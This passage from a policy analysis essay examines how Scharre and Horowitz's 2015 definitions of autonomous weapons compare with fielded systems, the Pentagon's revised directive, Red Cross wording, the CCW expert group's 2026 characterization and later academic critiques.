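Scharre and Horowitz found very few weapons that choose targets with nobody able to stop them. The only loitering munition they found in operation was the radar-hunting Harpy, which Israel had sold to Turkey, South Korea, India and China. The other weapon was the PMK-2 torpedo mine.

The United States had tried and abandoned similar weapons. It fielded a loitering anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile in the 1980s and withdrew it in the 1990s. It never deployed LOCAAS, which would have hunted tanks, or Tacit Rainbow, which would have hunted radars. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, cost, technical trouble and unease about autonomous targeting all contributed to such cancellations. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times.

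By 2017 there were four loitering munitions that could find and attack targets unaided, all of them Israeli. Two of them, the Harpy NG and the Orbiter 1K, were new. Another, the Harop, dates from 2005 in the SIPRI tables, so Scharre and Horowitz seem to have missed it or left it out because an operator can also control it. Its fully autonomous mode appears to be reserved for attacks on air defences. Azerbaijan reportedly kept a human in the loop when it used the Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016 against Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers.

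Boulanin and Verbruggen also count the British Brimstone missile, in the version that entered service in 2008, as able to select its own targets within an assigned area. The 2015 list was therefore slightly too short. Fully autonomous weapons were still rare, and the known loitering types mostly attacked radars, which are military objects that can be detected by their transmissions.

### Which limits still hold

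The campaign group Stop Killer Robots accepts much of this description. Its *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) says that weapons which use sensors to detect and strike targets had mostly been defensive, often fixed in place beside their operators, and limited to certain types of target. It adds that their capabilities had grown in recent years.

There is little sign that the limits on air defences and active protection systems have changed. In *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, a Harvard International Review interview from some years after the paper, Scharre still described all the systems that act faster than people can as defensive and supervised. But the restriction to vehicles with people inside was already loosening, since the SIPRI study discusses a Trophy mounted on an unmanned vehicle, which would apparently shut down if it lost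 contact with its remote operator.

Air defences also still hit the wrong aircraft. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters in March 2026 and that the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in December 2024. People may have ordered these shots, as they did on the Vincennes, so the cases do not show that automatic modes are to blame.

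The old limits look least secure for offensive weapons. Thomas (2026), in *Strategic Intelligence*, credits loitering munitions with an outsized effect on the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East. This is evidence that they are militarily important, but not that they are autonomous, because the term now also covers weapons that a person steers to the target, which were the large majority of loitering munitions in 2017.

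A Swedish test in January 2026 is better evidence. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), a small BAE Systems drone flew over a snowy test range, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped explosives on it. People had set and started the mission, and a pilot stood by with a working link throughout but did not intervene. Amir (2026) notes in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a map that humans had drawn.

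If nobody had chosen that vehicle or a specific group of vehicles beforehand, the drone was autonomous by Scharre and Horowitz's test, and the standby pilot made it human-supervised. Unlike the supervised systems in Appendix B, however, it went out to attack, carried nobody, and had no operator beside it who could shut it down. The strike was also only a demonstration, and BAE Systems Bofors did not mention it in its press release about the event.

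The reason for building such a drone matters more than the single test. In the interview, Scharre gave two compelling reasons to take people out of the loop. The first is speed, which explains the defences in Appendix B. Their supervisors can sit next to the weapons because the weapons protect the place where the supervisors are. The second is that an enemy may cut communications with an aircraft deep in its airspace. A drone built to operate without communications may have a supervisor during a test, but it will lose that supervisor in the conditions for which its users want it.

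## How the definitions fared at the United Nations and among scholars

Many governments and scholars now define autonomous weapons in words close to Scharre and Horowitz's, but they did not necessarily take those words from the 2015 paper. The phrase "select and engage" was already in the Pentagon's 2012 directive, and Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* traces the most common definition of lethal autonomous weapons to that directive. Better evidence of the paper's influence would be a citation or the use of wording that Scharre and Horowitz had changed, such as "intended" in the definition of an autonomous weapon.

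### Who used the paper

The clearest reuse of the three definitions was by Scharre and colleagues, who reprinted them in their primer for delegates to the April 2015 CCW meeting and referred readers to the February paper. This introduced the definitions to delegates who were trying to write one, but it does not show that any delegate adopted them.

SIPRI owes more to Scharre than to the CNAS paper. In a 2016 working paper for the SIPRI survey, Boulanin sorts approaches to autonomy into the same three dimensions as the CNAS paper. Boulanin credits them to Scharre, but cites a chapter in a 2015 NATO volume that Scharre co-edited. Boulanin also writes, without giving a source, that at least 30 countries had deployed automatic missile defences, a figure that may well come from CNAS.

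Boulanin used Scharre and Horowitz's scheme to argue that the CCW should discuss "autonomy in weapon systems" and drop LAWS as a category. The CCW did not do so. Boulanin also drew the line between weapons in a different place from Scharre and Horowitz. Boulanin's table of systems that select and engage targets without direct human involvement includes sensor-fused shells and the Brimstone missile alongside the Harpy, because they all match what they detect against stored signatures.

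Official definitions varied. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, collected twelve from states and international organisations. China's covered only lethal weapons that nobody can switch off, kill indiscriminately and learn beyond human expectations. The Dutch definition of 2017 was much closer to Scharre and Horowitz's idea of a fully autonomous weapon. It described a weapon that selects and engages targets "matching certain predefined criteria" after a human has launched it knowing that nobody can stop the attack. This definition fits the Harpy well but leaves out the supervised defences that Scharre and Horowitz count as autonomous.

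### The Red Cross and the Pentagon

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, traces the Red Cross's wording over a decade. In 2014 the Red Cross listed acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets as separate "critical functions". On 13 April 2015, the opening day of the meeting for which CNAS had written its primer, it redefined "select" to include searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target.

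The Red Cross counted searching for a target as part of selecting it, which conflicted with the CNAS paper. Under the Red Cross formula, an air-to-air missile that switches on its seeker and looks for an aircraft is already selecting a target, even though a pilot chose that aircraft. The Red Cross kept this formula until at least 2018. In 2025 it instead proposed that the CCW text list identification as a separate function.

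The Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 on 25 January 2023, when Horowitz was director of its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. The revision did not adopt the fix to the definitions that he and Scharre had proposed in 2015. It still defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets" without further intervention, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. The same missile can therefore meet both definitions.

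The revision also replaced "human operator" with "operator" and "human-supervised" with "operator-supervised". Sari notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, which makes these changes less significant.

### The wording that states agreed in 2026

Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all parties to the CCW, has conducted the talks on LAWS. Its members agreed in 2019 that autonomy in "the identification, selection or engagement of a target" was an essential characteristic of LAWS. They then spent much of 2024 to 2026 arguing about the words "identification" and "selection".

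In May 2025 the Chair cut "identify" from the draft because selecting a target includes identifying it. Many delegations approved, since a weapon would then have to do fewer things by itself to meet the definition. Others replied that identification and selection are distinct phases of targeting, and that the shorter wording made it less clear which weapons were outside the talks.

The word "identify" returned that autumn. Humans usually tell a weapon what its targets look like, so a government could use the word to claim that humans had done the identifying. In December, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) closed this loophole by stating that a system still counts if a human "sets the parameters of the target(s)". Some delegations then objected that the definition could include existing fire-and-forget and homing missiles. A sentence added in March 2026 excluded a system when the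 people behind the attack choose the specific target.

This repeated Gubrud's argument with Scharre and Horowitz, and the outcome matched Scharre and Horowitz's position. The definition excludes a missile that searches for an aircraft its pilot has chosen but includes a weapon that searches for anything matching a description.

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

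Hours before the adoption, the Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained for the record how the text was meant to be read. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them. He added that a system's purpose and primary function do not matter, and that the Group had considered and not adopted proposals that relied on them. This reading is close to Crootof's test and differs greatly from a definition based on what a system is "intended" to do.

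He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", in which "specific" was a late addition. According to United Nations transcripts, a delegation said on 31 August that the word might make the text more precise. The Chair said that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular enemy formation. A class of targets within which the system decides what to attack does not qualify. Scharre and Horowitz had left the limits of a "specific group" open. The Chair's answer is sensible because it means a commander cannot turn every radar in a province into a specific group just by naming the category.

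The 2012 directive already referred to specific groups of targets that an operator had selected, so this result can't simply be credited to the 2015 paper. The United States also pressed the point in Geneva, arguing in a September 2025 working paper, which Sari quotes, that an operator generally fires a lock-on-after-launch missile expecting it to find the intended target. Scharre and Horowitz had defended the same position, but it was Pentagon policy before they did. Judging by the wording, the CCW text seems more likely to share a source with the CNAS paper than to derive from it.

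### What states still dispute

In the EJIL: Talk! blog post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari discusses how much a "combination" can include. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, meaning those a weapon needs to work. A missile battery needs its launcher but can fire without data from the army's weather station, so the station was not part of the weapon. The Chair thought "operating together" meant the same. Sari doubts this because, in a modern network, one sensor may find the target, another may confirm it and a third machine may fire, and these roles can change during a battle. Equipment that is not itself a weapon might then need a legal review as part of one.

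Scharre and Horowitz would have the same trouble, since they too count sensors and communications links as parts of the weapon system. But under their definition, someone classifying a weapon can at least start with what a person decided, before working out which machine did what.

Sari reaches a similar view by a different argument. Even with a true autonomous weapon, humans choose the category of target and the machine finds a member of it, so both do part of the selecting. Sari concludes that a definition should depend on how the operator and the system divide the work. This division matters legally because attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. A crew that has picked a particular radar can do this before launch. If the crew has picked only a type of radar, Sari argues that the duty continues until the weapon has found an actual one, whereas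 the Red Cross suggests that the operator must fulfil it in full before launch.

States agreed on the characterization but not on what to do about the weapons. Turkey accepted it as a description but opposed using it as the basis for a treaty. At a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and called for negotiations on a protocol.

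The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft characterization "workable and principled". But it also asked for a ban on systems that target people and a rule limiting the targets of other systems to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting, the GGE recommended in its report that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026 endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how the Group's work should continue. The Group wrote the elements for an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so they do not settle whether any rules would be binding.

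### Harpy, Aegis and HARM under three definitions

The Harpy, Aegis and HARM show how far the definitions differ in practice.

| Weapon and use | Scharre and Horowitz, 2015 | Directive 3000.09, 2023 | GGE characterization, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, sent to search an area for radars | fully autonomous | autonomous | included |
| Aegis, in automatic mode | human-supervised autonomous | operator-supervised autonomous | included |
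| HARM, fired at a radar the crew has picked | semi-autonomous | semi-autonomous, arguably also autonomous | excluded |

The three definitions mostly classify these ordinary uses the same way, but the CCW text has no separate class for supervised weapons. The officer watching Aegis doesn't affect its classification, because the system can engage a target without that officer's intervention. In 2018 Britain took a narrower view of such defences, suggesting that the Phalanx detects targets by parameters a human has set but does not select them by its own reasoning. The 2026 text makes that position hard to maintain, because human-set parameters no longer exclude a weapon from the definition.

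The requirement of loss of life does not exclude Aegis, which is built to stop missiles but can also shoot down an aircraft with people in it. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the wording far too broad, because debris from an intercepted target can kill people on the ground. If such deaths count, "lethal" excludes very little, and even an active protection system on a tank could qualify.

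The HARM is hard to classify under these definitions. If a pilot fires one with no particular radar in mind, it is autonomous on that flight by Scharre and Horowitz's test, because nobody has chosen the target. Under the directive, its classification depends on whether one considers what it can do or what its designers intended. The CCW text includes the missile when it is fired this way, but excludes it when the crew has picked a radar.

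This wording is hard to reconcile with the Chair's statement that capability is what matters. The main clause describes what a system can do, but the exclusion depends on what people decided in a particular attack. The Pentagon's definitions mix the two in much the same way. Such a mixture could work for a rule about using weapons, but it is much less suited to a rule about developing or buying them, because at that stage nobody has chosen a target.

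### The premise that autonomous weapons do not yet exist

Scharre and Horowitz reasoned that autonomous weapons generally do not exist, so a definition that covers many existing weapons is almost certainly wrong. The philosophers Lundgren and Wood hold that a basic definition should instead be "time-neutral", meaning that it should not be designed to ensure that the thing defined does or does not exist. Their main example is the British Ministry of Defence, which in 2017 reserved "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher-level intent and direction", and declared that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

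Taddeo and Blanchard had made a similar complaint about Britain and about France, which said that such weapons "do not currently exist". A government can renounce a machine that nobody knows how to build without limiting the weapons it is developing.

The objection applies only partly to Scharre and Horowitz, who used the premise to check their definition against what people meant. Campaigners and diplomats in 2014 were worried about something new, so a definition that included a Second World War torpedo probably didn't match their concern. Lundgren and Wood also appeal to common usage when they reject definitions that depart too far from it.

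Such a check can become outdated as usage changes. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) gives "capable of selecting and engaging targets" as the predominant view, and treats autonomous weapons as something armies already have. Scharre and Horowitz had softened the premise within two months, when Scharre and colleagues told delegates in the April 2015 primer that "some simple forms of autonomous weapons already exist", generally as supervised defences. That was a better description, and it did not require any change to their definitions.

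### Too broad or too demanding

Lundgren and Wood call the select-and-engage definition the "standard view". They say it covers anti-radiation missiles, missile defences and even landmines, and they think it is too broad to use alone. Some of their examples are strained, such as a chatbot that picks people online and sends them propaganda. The chatbot "selects" and "engages" people only through a play on words, and the Pentagon's definition applies only to weapon systems. Lundgren and Wood also worry that the standard view covers attack dogs and human soldiers.

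Lundgren and Wood make a better point about broken weapons. If an autonomous weapon is defined as one that "can" select targets, a faulty one doesn't meet the definition until someone repairs it. They would add "if properly functioning". Scharre and Horowitz's use of "intended" already solves this problem, since a broken weapon is still intended to select targets.

Taddeo and Blanchard propose a longer definition, built on autonomy, adaptation, human control and purpose. They define an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to reach a goal in a changing environment without another agent's direct intervention. Its users deploy it to exert kinetic force on a physical object or a person, and it can "identify, select or attack the target" unaided. It may also be able to change its own transition rules, which govern how it moves from one state to another.

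Lundgren and Wood treat this definition as the leading example of a "demanding view", and several of their objections are sound. It leaves out jamming and cyber-attacks. It also depends on the purpose of each deployment, so an armed drone would stop being an autonomous weapon whenever its users sent it only to observe, and would become one again if they changed its orders in flight.

Lundgren and Wood's most serious charge is that Taddeo and Blanchard's definition settles the legal debate in advance. They argue that no army could properly test a weapon that rewrites its own programming, so any weapon that met the definition would be illegal to use. This misreads the definition, because Taddeo and Blanchard say that a weapon "may also" be able to change its transition rules, which makes the ability optional. They do require a change of internal state, but an ordinary homing missile arguably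 meets that requirement whenever it updates its estimate of the target's position. The charge has more force against Taddeo and Blanchard's later articles, which, according to Lundgren and Wood, criticise autonomous weapons on the assumption that the weapons keep learning in the field.

Lundgren and Wood also object that an "agent" must be able to bear responsibility, which would put such weapons far in the future. But computer scientists use the word more broadly, and Boulanin notes that Russell and Norvig's textbook applies it to anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them. In that sense of the word, Taddeo and Blanchard's definition is easy to meet. Because it uses "or", a HARM that attacks a radar unaided could qualify even though its crew had identified and selected the radar.

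These works also use the loop terms differently. For Scharre and Horowitz, a weapon with a human in the loop is semi-autonomous, whereas Taddeo and Blanchard allow an autonomous weapon to have a human in, on or out of the loop. Lundgren and Wood summarise the standard view as being that an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without "contemporaneous human input, oversight, or intervention". Taken literally, this would exclude a weapon with a human on the loop, but the Pentagon definition they quote as their model expressly includes such weapons.

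Lundgren and Wood propose replacing the search for a single definition with a base definition that users extend with modules to suit their purpose. They start with "autonomous systems", which are machine-based and can pursue a task set by a human without further human input at the time. They then add weapons, so the base definition covers machine-based weapon systems that, if properly functioning and once activated, "can identify, select, and engage targets without contemporaneous human input". The modules specify, for example, whether a weapon attacks people or equipment, or whether its role is defensive.

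This is a practical way to keep people from arguing about different machines under one name. The Red Cross's proposals in Geneva already have roughly this form, with a broad characterization first and separate rules for weapons that target people. But the modules do not settle what "select" means in the base definition. Lundgren and Wood count anti-radiation missiles as autonomous under a nearly identical definition, while Sari says that a HARM, which is one such missile, does not select a target when it is fired at a known radar. An air force could accept the base definition and still maintain that its HARMs fall outside it because its pilots select the targets.
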